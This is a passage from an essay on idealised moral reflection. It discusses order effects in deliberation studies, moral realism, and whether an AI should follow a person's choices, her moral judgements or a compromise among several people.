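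People in the Colorado groups came to agree more with those around them, but what they agreed on depended on which city they lived in. This gives reason to worry that the conclusions of an idealised deliberator who creates her own colleagues would depend on whom she creates first.

All of this is weak evidence about unlimited reflection. The order effects appeared within one sitting. They might disappear once a person had considered every case in every order, as the influence of the starting mixture does in the second urn game. Or they might persist by affecting which principles she adopts, as the influence of early draws does in the first. Short studies can't distinguish these possibilities because both look the same at the beginning. The philosophers had decades instead of minutes, but none was fully informed, and they could advance their careers by disagreeing. A more informative study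 would give people the same arguments in random orders and follow them for years to see whether their views grew closer or further apart.

### What "right" adds to "settled"

If moral realism is true, the answer that reflection settles on is only evidence of what is right, and the strength of that evidence depends on who agrees. Agreement among humans, aliens and AI systems that started from very different values would be much stronger evidence than agreement among humans alone, because humans share much of their evolved psychology.

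If moral realism is true, people's choices may also differ from their moral judgements. Forethought argues that realism makes people more likely to reach the same moral beliefs but less likely to act on them, since the truth may seem alien to them. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, some will avoid learning anything that would oblige them to make large sacrifices. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate, people may accept the truth and ignore it, as many do with their beliefs about giving to charity. So a fully informed person could correctly judge that one society of artificial minds is better and still choose the other. An AI that follows her choice would then act differently from one that follows her moral judgement.

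If realism is false, a person's settled verdict can be defined as right for her, provided every reasonable way of idealising her gives the same result. With several people, this definition may give a different right answer for each, and an AI that serves them all needs some way to compromise. Carlsmith would add that even a person with a single settled verdict may decline to be guided by it. On his view, the verdict is the right standard for her partly because she decides to accept it, and an AI can't make that decision for her by predicting where her reflection would end.

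Carlsmith used to think that people could avoid taking sides on moral realism by reflecting as well as they can. If there is a moral truth that good reflection reaches, they will find it. If there is one that reflection might miss, they have still made their best attempt. If there is none, the result of their reflection determines what is valuable for them. He has since become more sceptical, because "reflect as well as you can" doesn't pick out one procedure, and someone still has to decide, for example, whether to read an egoist's novel.
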